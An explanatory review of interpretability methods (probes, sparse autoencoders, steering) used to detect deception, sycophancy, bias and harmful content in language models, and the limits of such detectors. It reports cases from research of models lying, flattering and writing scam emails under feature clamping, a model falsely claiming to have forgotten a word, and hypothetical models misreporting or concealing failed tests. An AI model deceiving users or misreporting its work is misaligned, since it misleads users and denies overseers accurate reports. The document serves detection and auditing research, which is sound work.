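# Internal features for deception, sycophancy, bias and harmful content in language models, and their use in detection, auditing and filtering

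## What an internal feature is and how it is found

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes long lists of numbers that its users never see. Interpretability researchers study these numbers and have found patterns in them that correlate with recognisable concepts, such as a famous bridge, the mood of a film review or a bug in a piece of code. They call such a pattern an internal feature. Some features matter for safety, including those for lying, flattery, weapons and a person's race or gender. Developers hope to use them to detect deception, examine a model before its release and screen out dangerous requests.

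People often confuse three claims about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence: that a concept can be read from the model's internal numbers, that the concept affects what the model writes, and that its presence means the model is misbehaving. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the literature often conflates reading a concept with showing that the model uses it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) caution in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a model can contain information about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone.

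### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector at a given position to compute an update, which it adds to that vector. Researchers call the resulting running sum the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. A sentence of 20 tokens in a model of 40 layers therefore yields 800 activations, and a researcher has to decide which to look at.

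Information in these models only flows forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's activation at "bar" is the same in both sentences because it has not yet processed the words that settle the meaning. Anything that depends on a whole statement can therefore appear only once the model has reached the end of that statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for where this happens in LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. They gave the model a prompt that ended with a false statement (Chicago is in Canada), replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a true version (Toronto is in Canada), and measured how far each swap moved the prediction from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the last word of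 the statement and the full stop after it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they then read the activations in layer 15 at the full stop.

Most experiments find that reading and steering concepts works best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six concepts, including sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness, in which both worked best at layer 15 of 28. There is no settled explanation for this, because the mathematical arguments for why concepts should take a simple form apply only to the last layer, where experiments often find the pattern weaker.

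### Concepts as directions

The simple form in question is a direction. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in the same space. To measure how far an activation $x$ points along a direction $d$, one takes the dot product $x \cdot d$: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The linear representation hypothesis holds that the model represents concepts in this way, with a larger dot product for a stronger presence of the concept. An activation is then a weighted sum,

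$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $z_i$ is how strongly the text expresses it.

The hypothesis is false as a claim about all concepts, because several language models arrange the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute it, since a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of those concepts. They would tie every claim to a single model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. The definition made a large difference in a small model that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear classifier using the model's activations correctly identified whether a square held a black or a white piece 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers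 changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%. A search for a concept such as deception may likewise fail only because the researcher's definition doesn't match how the model represents the concept.

Concepts in language models rarely seem to have a neuron (a single entry of the list) to themselves, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the axis of one neuron can cut across several of these directions at once.

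In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect on purpose by training a tiny network to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In this arrangement the features interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, a dot product with its neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 instead of zero. This does little harm as long as few features are active together.

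*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at a time, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough to represent them all and read each one back with a dot product. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The paper also distinguishes the vector along which the model writes a concept from the vector that reads it best. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat then gives the activation (1.6, 0.8), the sum of the two. A dot product with the cat direction gives 1.6 instead of 1 because the two directions overlap. The reading vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to "happy", so its dot product with the activation is 1.

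### The difference between two means

The simplest way to find a direction is to collect two contrasting sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, run the model on both and average the activations of each set. The direction is the difference,

$$d = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-},$$

where $\mu^{+}$ is the mean activation of the examples with the concept and $\mu^{-}$ the mean of those without. The method needs labels, because someone has to sort the examples.

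Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that honest answers have the average activation (1, 0) and deceptive ones (3, 2). The direction is (3, 2) − (1, 0) = (2, 2). A new answer with the activation (2.5, 1.0) scores 2 × 2.5 + 2 × 1.0 = 7. The honest mean scores 2, the deceptive mean scores 10, and their midpoint, (2, 1), scores 6. The new answer therefore falls slightly on the deceptive side, with a score 62.5% of the way from the honest mean to the deceptive one.

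The direction captures whatever differs between the two sets, which may include more than the concept. Marks and Tegmark used simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The truth of these statements correlates strongly with how probable the text is (0.85 for the largest LLaMA-2 model), so a direction found on them alone might track probable wording. In negated statements ("Paris is not in France"), the correlation is −0.63, so adding them to the training examples makes probability a poor predictor of truth.

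### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one weighted sum of the activation. Logistic regression, the standard way to train it, turns the sum into a probability,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

and adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the average of

$$-\,y \log p - (1 - y)\log(1 - p)$$

over the training examples, where the label $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. A confident wrong answer costs a great deal under this loss and a confident right answer almost nothing. The vector $w$ serves as the direction. Probes need labels just as the difference in means does.

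The simplest design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages $w \cdot x$ over all tokens in a text, though other designs suit long inputs better. Google uses probes of this family in its Gemini models. They add little computation because the model already computes its activations and the probe only has to calculate a small sum. Checking the text with a second language model could double the cost of serving the first.

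Logistic regression does not in general return the same direction as the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark describe the case in which truth has one direction and an unrelated feature has another, not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts $w$ away from the unrelated feature to reduce its interference. The difference in means stays on the truth direction, as long as the unrelated feature is equally common in both sets. One can also add a tilt to the difference in means by hand, with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the entries of the activation vary together within each set:

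$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}).$$

In the two-dimensional example, the tilt can reverse the classification. Suppose that within both sets the horizontal entry has variance 4, the vertical entry has variance 1.5, and their covariance is 2. The corrected direction is then (−0.5, 2). The new activation (2.5, 1.0) now scores 0.75, below the midpoint's score of 1, so the answer is classified as honest. This is because, at a horizontal entry of 2.5, the vertical entry averages 0.75 among honest answers and 1.75 among deceptive ones, and the observed 1.0 is much closer to the honest average.

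Marks and Tegmark recommend the correction only for new data of the same kind as the training data, because the pattern of interference may differ in other data. In their tests, the difference in means classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and intervening along its directions had more effect on the model's output.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both of these methods find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from a great mass of unsorted text. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. The encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

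$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i.$$

Training minimises the average of the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert.$$

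The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total feature activity, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. To rebuild the earlier activation (2.5, 1.0), a dictionary with the two axes as its features needs 2.5 of one and 1.0 of the other, a total of 3.5. If the dictionary also has a diagonal feature of length 1, then 1.5 of the horizontal feature and 1.41 of the diagonal rebuild the same point for a total of 2.91, so the penalty favours this description. Over many activations, training settles on directions that describe the data with little total activity and most features at zero.

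Each feature has an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that writes it, as in the happy-cat example. Researchers usually take the decoder vector as the feature's direction. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

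Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. It can find concepts that nobody had thought to search for, but someone still has to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most, and a plausible label can be wrong.

Methods that use labelled examples have so far done better than SAEs for concepts that can be named in advance. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each labelled method had 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive, and the test included misleading examples in which a related word appeared in another sense. The difference in means was among the best at detection, and SAEs were not competitive. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute part of this gap to how the SAE features were named, since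 SAEs did much better when labelled data was used to choose and name the features. But their rebuttal concerns control of the model's output, so it doesn't change the result on detection.

### Steering and clamping

A good score on labelled texts shows that one can read a concept. To find out whether the direction affects the output, researchers change the activation while the model runs and look at what it writes. In steering they add a multiple of the direction,

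$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

with a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the concept and a negative one to weaken it. In the running example, $\alpha = -0.5$ moves the activation from (2.5, 1.0) to (1.5, 0), and its score falls from 7 to 3, well on the honest side. Whether the model's answer then becomes more honest is a matter for experiment.

Clamping is the version for SAE features. It fixes feature $i$ at a chosen value $c$, whatever the text:

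$$x' = x + \left(c - f_i(x)\right) w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i.$$

All other features, and the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, stay unchanged. Templeton and colleagues applied this at every token and stated $c$ as a multiple of the feature's maximum value on ordinary text. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

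That figure also shows a limit of the method. Getting interesting results usually required going beyond the maximum value the feature reaches on ordinary text, and at around a hundred times that maximum the output became nonsense. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage". A successful clamp is good evidence that a direction can change the output in the expected way, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at its natural strength.

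Comparisons of steering methods depend heavily on how much data each method gets. In seven cases where clamping had worked, Templeton and colleagues also tried steering with a difference in means computed from only one or two examples per side. This worked about as well as clamping in two cases and failed in the other five, including sycophancy and secrecy. They add that with more examples it might match or beat the SAE features. In a larger test by Wu and colleagues, difference in means did beat SAE features, and prompting the model worked better than any change to its activations.

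### How to measure a detector

Each method produces a score, and the operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Recall is the share of positive cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

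A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive answers if few false alarms are acceptable. For example, a detector might score 10 deceptive answers and 100 honest ones. It gives two deceptive answers 0.95 and the other eight 0.70. Two honest answers score 0.90, perhaps because they discuss a famous fraud, and the other 98 score below 0.50. The top two deceptive answers score higher than all 100 honest ones, and the other eight score higher than 98 of them. The deceptive answer therefore scores higher in 200 + 784 = 984 of the 1,000 possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, which makes the AUROC 0.984. If the operator can accept no false alarms, the threshold has to be above 0.90, and the detector catches only 2 of the 10 deceptive answers. At a threshold of 0.60 it catches all ten, with a false positive rate of 2%.

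True cases are rare in ordinary use, so at a false-alarm rate of two per cent, most alarms would be false. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, there would be about 20,000 false alarms. Operators therefore want strict thresholds. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, harmless requests when they set theirs.

The same thing happens without any odd outliers. Jørgensen and Hansen use a simulation in which the scores of negative cases follow a bell curve around 0 and those of positive cases a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC of such a detector works out at 0.92. Its recall depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept:

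| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 84% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% |

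## The Claude 3 Sonnet features and what makes a feature a detector

The Claude 3 Sonnet study, which Anthropic published in May 2024 and posted again as a preprint in May 2026, provided the first inventory of features covering deception, sycophancy, bias and harmful content in one commercial model. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, including features for lying, flattery and weapons. The study provides much less evidence about whether such a feature could detect when a model lies, flatters or helps someone build a weapon.

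### What the study found

Nobody can read through 34 million features, so the researchers searched with prompts. They took a text about a concept and looked at which features were most active on its words. Many of these features tracked punctuation or phrasing, so they often used several texts on the same subject. They kept the features that were active on all of them and discarded any that were also active on contrasting texts. Claude wrote some of the texts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good, and most of the labels in the study's longer list of safety features.

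The table gives the main examples. Clamping values are multiples of each feature's observed maximum.

| Feature | Texts that activate it most | Clamped to | What Claude then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Covert operations, anonymous gifts, secret court orders | 5× | A plan, on a scratchpad, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Treacherous turns | People or companies that show their real aims once they have the upper hand | No result reported | |
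| Sycophantic praise | Lines such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable" | 5× | Extravagant praise for a false claim |
| Gender bias awareness | Remarks on the share of women among nurses or teachers | 5× | Only female pronouns for a nurse |
| Hatred and slurs | Racist and other abuse | 20× | Racist abuse, alternating with self-condemnation |
| Biological weapons | Discussion of disease agents as weapons | No result reported | |
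| Scam emails | Scam and spam messages | 10× | An appeal for money that Claude normally refused to write |

In the sycophancy example, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the saying is old, but with the feature clamped, it called the user an unmatched genius. In the scam example, the user asked for an email requesting money from someone but didn't mention fraud. Claude normally refused, but with the feature clamped, it wrote an urgent request for a million dollars.

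The nurse example is harder to interpret. When a user asked Claude to finish a sentence about a nurse, it normally offered five endings, three with "she" and two with "he". With the feature clamped, which is most active on discussions of gender imbalance, Claude used only female pronouns but also remarked that they show how gender stereotypes shape the way people speak.

The labels are less settled than they appear in the table. Templeton and colleagues describe the biological weapons feature in the main text as related to the production of such weapons, but label it "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in their longer list. The difference matters for a filter meant to block instructions for making these weapons but not newspaper articles about them.

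Deception corresponds to several features rather than one. The list has ten under "Deception and social manipulation", including features for people who lie about what they have done, institutions that mislead the public, and people who get close to someone for an ulterior motive. Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle-sized one had two, and the largest had eleven. A detector that monitors a single feature may therefore cover only part of the concept its operator wants to detect.

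Some concepts have no feature. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely to have its own feature if its name appeared often in text. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the researchers would expect to need a dictionary with about a billion working features. An obscure but dangerous technique might have no feature of its own, although the model could still express it through a combination of broader features.

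### The request to forget

The study comes closest to detecting dishonesty in a single prompt, in which a user asked Claude to forget a word. Claude could not do this, because the word stays in the text it processes, but it claimed that it had. The researchers looked at the features active just before its final answer and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

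Unlike the other examples, this one includes an observation of the model without any clamp, in which the conflict feature was active while Claude was about to say something untrue. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted this, and a search limited to features labelled "lying" would have missed the conflict feature.

The conflict feature is untested as a detector. The researchers do not report how active it is before honest answers, and the texts that activate it most describe people facing dilemmas, so it would probably activate whenever a user asks for advice on a painful decision. It also seems unlikely to have caused the false claim, since strengthening it made Claude more honest.

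### The argument from feature to detector

Using a feature to detect misconduct relies on four premises:

1. The concept has a direction in the model's activations.
2. The direction is active when the model does the thing.
3. The direction is quiet when the model only reads or writes about the thing.
4. This remains true on data that nobody used to find the feature.

A direction that stays quiet during misconduct gives low recall, and one that is active during mere talk gives a high false positive rate.

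The study gives good evidence that many of these concepts have directions. To check how well labels fit, the researchers tested four features, which were labeled as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations matched the label consistently, and weak ones less so. The researchers chose these four features because their meaning was easy to judge, and none of them concerns safety.

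"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested a feature for errors in code more thoroughly than it tested the deception features. The code error feature was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in a set of walking directions, which ruled out the simpler explanation that it detects typing errors. The paper contains no comparable tests of the deception features on text that resembles deception but isn't deceptive.

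The ratings measure what Templeton and colleagues call specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. They had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present, and offer only a basic check on the bridge feature. An operator needs to know both. Even excellent specificity for a concept is weak evidence about the model's conduct. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages, of which 950 concern deception and five show the model deceiving someone. The feature's label is right 95% of the time, but an alarm for deceptive conduct based on the feature is right only 0.5% of the time.

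The only evidence that the direction is active when the model misbehaves comes from the request to forget. Templeton and colleagues list broader questions as open, such as which features are active during jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and which are active in a model trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger.

The study gives less support to the premise that the direction stays inactive when a text only discusses the concept, and much of its evidence suggests the opposite. The researchers found most of the features by writing texts about the concepts. The passages that activate the features most come from public collections of web pages and other text, which include no conversations in Claude's own format. The feature for unsafe code is active both on code with security holes and on abstract discussion of security holes. Templeton and colleagues see this breadth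 as a reason for optimism, because an SAE trained on discussions of a danger may then also detect a concrete case. The breadth does help someone searching a model for relevant features, but it also causes more false positives when a feature is used as an alarm.

Anthropic's summary of the study says that the scam feature is active when Claude reads a scam email, and that this presumably helps Claude recognise the scam and warn the user. An alarm on that feature would go off while Claude was protecting someone. A feature for harmful content can even contribute to a refusal. The researchers estimated that, when a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in Claude's reply was a general one for drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse.

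There is some evidence that features carry over to new data. The SAEs were trained only on text, but the Golden Gate Bridge feature is also active on pictures of the bridge. It was also the most active feature on average when the model read the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. However, recognising the same landmark in Greek text and in a photograph is a much smaller step than generalising from human liars in film dialogue to a model's own false statements. Templeton and colleagues claim that many of these features could plausibly be useful for safety, but they say explicitly that their work does not show that any of them are.

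### A novel, a definition and a lie

A model can represent a concept without carrying out the behaviour, as when it processes a text about deception. The reverse may also be possible. A model deceives when it gives someone a false belief, and its words need not mention deceit. For example, "I have forgotten the word" is a lie or an honest report depending on facts outside the sentence. Three cases show what this means for a detector.

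Suppose a user asks for a summary of a novel whose hero lies to his wife. The study lists a feature for people who pretend to do things or lie about what they have done, and that label fits the novel exactly. The feature would probably be active both while the model reads the novel and while it writes the summary, although nobody is deceiving the user. Raising the detection threshold may not help. Templeton and colleagues note that the bias features are often most active on blunt material such as a racist screed, while weaker activity can sometimes correspond to subtler discrimination. If deception features behave the same way, a melodramatic novel will score higher than a discreet lie. Lowering the threshold to catch the lie would include weaker activations, where features match their labels less well.

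A request for a definition of flattery raises a milder version of the problem. The sycophantic praise feature might not activate on a dry definition, since the passages that activate it most contain actual flattery, much of it addressed to emperors and masters. But a helpful definition includes an example, so Claude would write a flattering sentence without flattering anyone. The operator could remove some false alarms by checking only the activations over Claude's answer, but not those caused by the example, and the activations over the answer still carry information from the question. A sycophancy detector has to register whom the praise is for and whether it is deserved, and nothing in the study shows that this feature does either.

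Finally, suppose Claude lies to its user by saying it has run a test when it has not. The answer reads like an honest report, so a deception feature would be active only if the model represented its own statement as deceptive without any cue from the wording. It may do so, but the study's only case of this kind is the request to forget, where the researchers singled out the feature for inner conflict rather than one for deception. On the study's evidence, a deception feature could well be more active on the novel than on the lie, which would make it a poor detector of lying.

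Features with alarming labels are also active in harmless conversations. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions such as "How are you doing?" and "What's going on in your head?", and removed the features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included one for people who insincerely say they are fine and one for an AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity. They warn against inferring malicious goals from this. A model might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that it was trained to be harmless.

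### What clamping can prove

Clamping is the study's main evidence that the safety features do more than activate when a topic appears. It shows that the model's later layers respond to a feature's direction in a way that fits its label. There is good reason to take this seriously, because Templeton and colleagues chose each label from texts in which the feature was active, then clamped the feature in conversations where it was inactive, and the output still matched the label.

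Jørgensen and Hansen also use steering to check labels. A feature can seem to mean one thing in one collection of texts and something else in another, and testing its effect on the model's output avoids this problem. They matched SAE features in Gemma 2 to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They then steered the model while it followed unrelated instructions and measured whether the tagged subject appeared in its answers. They found the features "surprisingly causal" of their labels. But a feature passes this test if it makes the model write about baseball, for example, which confirms the feature's topic but does not show that it tracks conduct.

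Clamping the secrecy feature also does not show that the feature can reliably detect lies. It shows that Claude plans a lie when the feature is very high, but a detector relies on the converse, that the feature is high when Claude plans a lie. This does not follow, because a model might have several ways of producing a lie. Clamping does not rule out false alarms either, since the feature may be moderately active in many innocent texts without changing what the model does.

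The clamps were also far outside the normal range, at 5 to 20 times the observed maximum in most of the examples and twice the maximum even in the request to forget. Templeton and colleagues changed only one feature at a time, and they suspect that clamping takes such high values to make up for the several related features that would normally be active with it. They say that the clamp in the hatred example in some sense forced the model to do something it had been trained to resist strongly, and that the result does not mean Claude would write racist abuse in normal operation.

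A clamp is also less selective than it looks. Feature directions overlap, as "cat" and "happy" did in the earlier example, so a push along one also moves the activation along its neighbours. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, give the size of this effect. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$ (0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are identical), a push of $\alpha$ along one shifts the other by about

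$$\alpha c.$$

In one of the Gemma 2 dictionaries, the features examined had an average similarity of 0.39 to their closest neighbour. Suppose a secrecy feature has a similarity of 0.4 to a feature for revenge plots, and both have the same maximum. At its natural maximum, the secrecy feature shifts the activation along the neighbour's direction by 0.4 of the neighbour's maximum. Clamping the secrecy feature to 5× its maximum raises that shift to twice the neighbour's maximum, and clamping it to 20× raises it to eight times. The neighbour is then far outside its normal range and may contribute substantially to the output.

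Khan and colleagues tested whether this crowding matters in practice. They selected features related to refusal in four open models and looked for the smallest push to each that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Features with closer neighbours generally needed a smaller push. The rank correlation between closeness and push size was −0.55 in the strongest case, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. In that model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

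This is consistent with the neighbours contributing to the effect, but the evidence is indirect. The correlation was no stronger than −0.27 in a Llama model, and in a Qwen model it disappeared among the features that could be steered. The keyword test for refusals missed over 40% of them when checked against an independent judge. Khan and colleagues also left side effects for later work, so they don't know what else changed in the output.

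A better test of what a feature does in ordinary use is to switch it off where it is naturally active. Templeton and colleagues did this for two harmless prompts, setting one feature at a time to zero at one token. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers ranked only 97th and 70th by activity, but both were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento. Across the two prompts, the correlation between a feature's activity and the effect of removing it was 0.12. A detector measures only activity, which in these examples was a poor guide to which features affected the model's output. The study reports no such removals for the secrecy or sycophancy features, so their contribution when Claude lies or flatters in ordinary use is unknown.

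## Deception: what it covers and which patterns are reported

Claude 3 Sonnet has several deception features, so anyone building a detector has to decide what it should detect. A lie, an omission and an honest mistake may each leave a different trace in the activations, or none.

### Lies, mistakes and omissions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it. Under this definition, a statement can be a lie even if it turns out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner invents a hiding place to mislead his interrogators, and the man they are looking for happens to be there. Novelists and actors don't lie in this sense, because they don't expect anyone to believe their words.

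Under this definition, staying silent is never lying, but people can deceive without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before.

Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To see how it differs from the other cases, suppose a model runs 200 tests on a program and three fail.

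| Case | What the model does | Internal signal that could tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Misreads the results and reports that all tests passed | No sign of dishonesty, since the model represents its claim as true |
| Lie | Reads the results correctly and reports that all tests passed | The model represents the claim as false while asserting it |
| Strategic deception | Reports that all tests passed so that the user will release the program | A representation of what the user will come to believe, tied to a goal |
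| Concealment | Reports that 197 tests passed and leaves out the failures | A representation of the failures, together with one of withholding them |
| Role-play on request | Writes a scene, at the user's request, in which an engineer lies about the tests | The model represents the engineer's claim as false, but also as fiction |

A model might not have all of these representations. The cases also overlap, since strategic deception can involve lying or concealment. Concealment looks especially hard to detect, because every answer omits nearly all the information the model has, and a detector would have to find a sign that a particular omission was deliberate.

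Telling a lie from a mistake requires knowing what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, if it answers consistently. They ask a neutral question three times, then put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, and count a lie when its answer there conflicts with its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a test of factual accuracy is a poor substitute for a test of honesty.

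This procedure assumes that the model keeps its belief when the situation changes, but Smith and colleagues found a case where it may not. When a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt changed what the model believed about itself, which would make the claim an honest mistake.

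Role-play causes the opposite problem. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who hides a security incident from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's rigid posture and unwavering eyes in the style of a novel. The benchmark counts the reply as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

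It is also hard to show that deception is strategic. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One could find out by watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can vary what the other party in a prompt knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Without such checks, a detector may do well on trained reflexes that have little in common internally with a deliberate plan.

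Smith and colleagues consider detecting known falsehoods instead, whatever the motive behind them. Examples of these are much easier to produce, but the problems of belief and role-play remain. A detector of known falsehoods would also miss Mary's answer to John, unless a follow-up question forced her to choose between the truth and an outright lie.

### Directions for truth

The table's signal for a lie requires the model to represent a claim as false, and early work looked for this representation in plain factual statements. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers largely share one truth direction in the larger LLaMA-2 models. Probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy.

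The direction that separates true from false statements seems to become more general as models grow. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements containing "larger than" separated along one direction, while those containing "smaller than" separated along the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along the same direction.

Marks and Tegmark also shifted the models' activations along a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations while the models labelled statements as true or false. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction found by difference in means scored 0.85, and the one found by logistic regression scored 0.33. These results are good evidence that the model uses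 the learned direction when it judges such statements.

A truth direction is not enough to detect lies, because the researchers supplied the statements and the model was not asserting them to anyone. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception from what they mean by truth, as well as obedience, such as when a user asks for an incorrect answer and the model says that Paris is in Egypt. Because they used only uncontroversial facts, they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed".

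If a truth probe is trained only on a model's truthful answers, it may learn to track the answer the model is about to give instead of the true answer, because the two are always the same in its training data. Its readings would then reverse when the model lies. The results in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fit this explanation. Probes fitted only on truthful contexts had an AUROC near 0 on deceptive ones at the model's final layer, which means they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The truth was still readable in the activations, since probes fitted on both truthful and deceptive contexts reached 1.000, even on a model that had learned to deceive because training rewarded it.

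### Directions for honesty

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues varied the instruction instead of the statement. They presented each true statement once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They cut the statement off after each token in turn, recorded the activation at that point under both instructions, and subtracted one from the other. Since the words of the statement are the same in both versions, the difference mostly reflects the instruction.

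To combine these differences into one direction, they reversed the sign of every other difference and then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Reversing the signs makes whatever the pairs have in common point one way in half of the cases and the opposite way in the other half, so it becomes a large source of variation. The resulting direction distinguished the two instructions in over 90% of held-out examples.

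The researchers built a lie detector from it by adding up the dishonesty scores of the 20 middle layers at each token. In one test, the model played a student who had thrown away the teacher's gradebook and had to report his own grade. It first reported the true D−. When the user added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and remarked that this was a lie. The detector responded more strongly to the false answer than to the true one.

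But it also flagged the words "say that I did better" in the first answer, where the model was explaining why it is important *not* to lie. The direction was derived from instructions about the model's own conduct, yet it produced the same kind of false alarm that a novel about a liar might cause.

Zou and colleagues also report that the detector flags hallucinations, the false statements models make up when they lack knowledge, and they present this as a sign of breadth. By their own definitions, however, an honest model asserts what it believes and a truthful one avoids asserting falsehoods, so a hallucination can be untruthful without being dishonest. The detector may partly track something other than dishonesty, such as low confidence.

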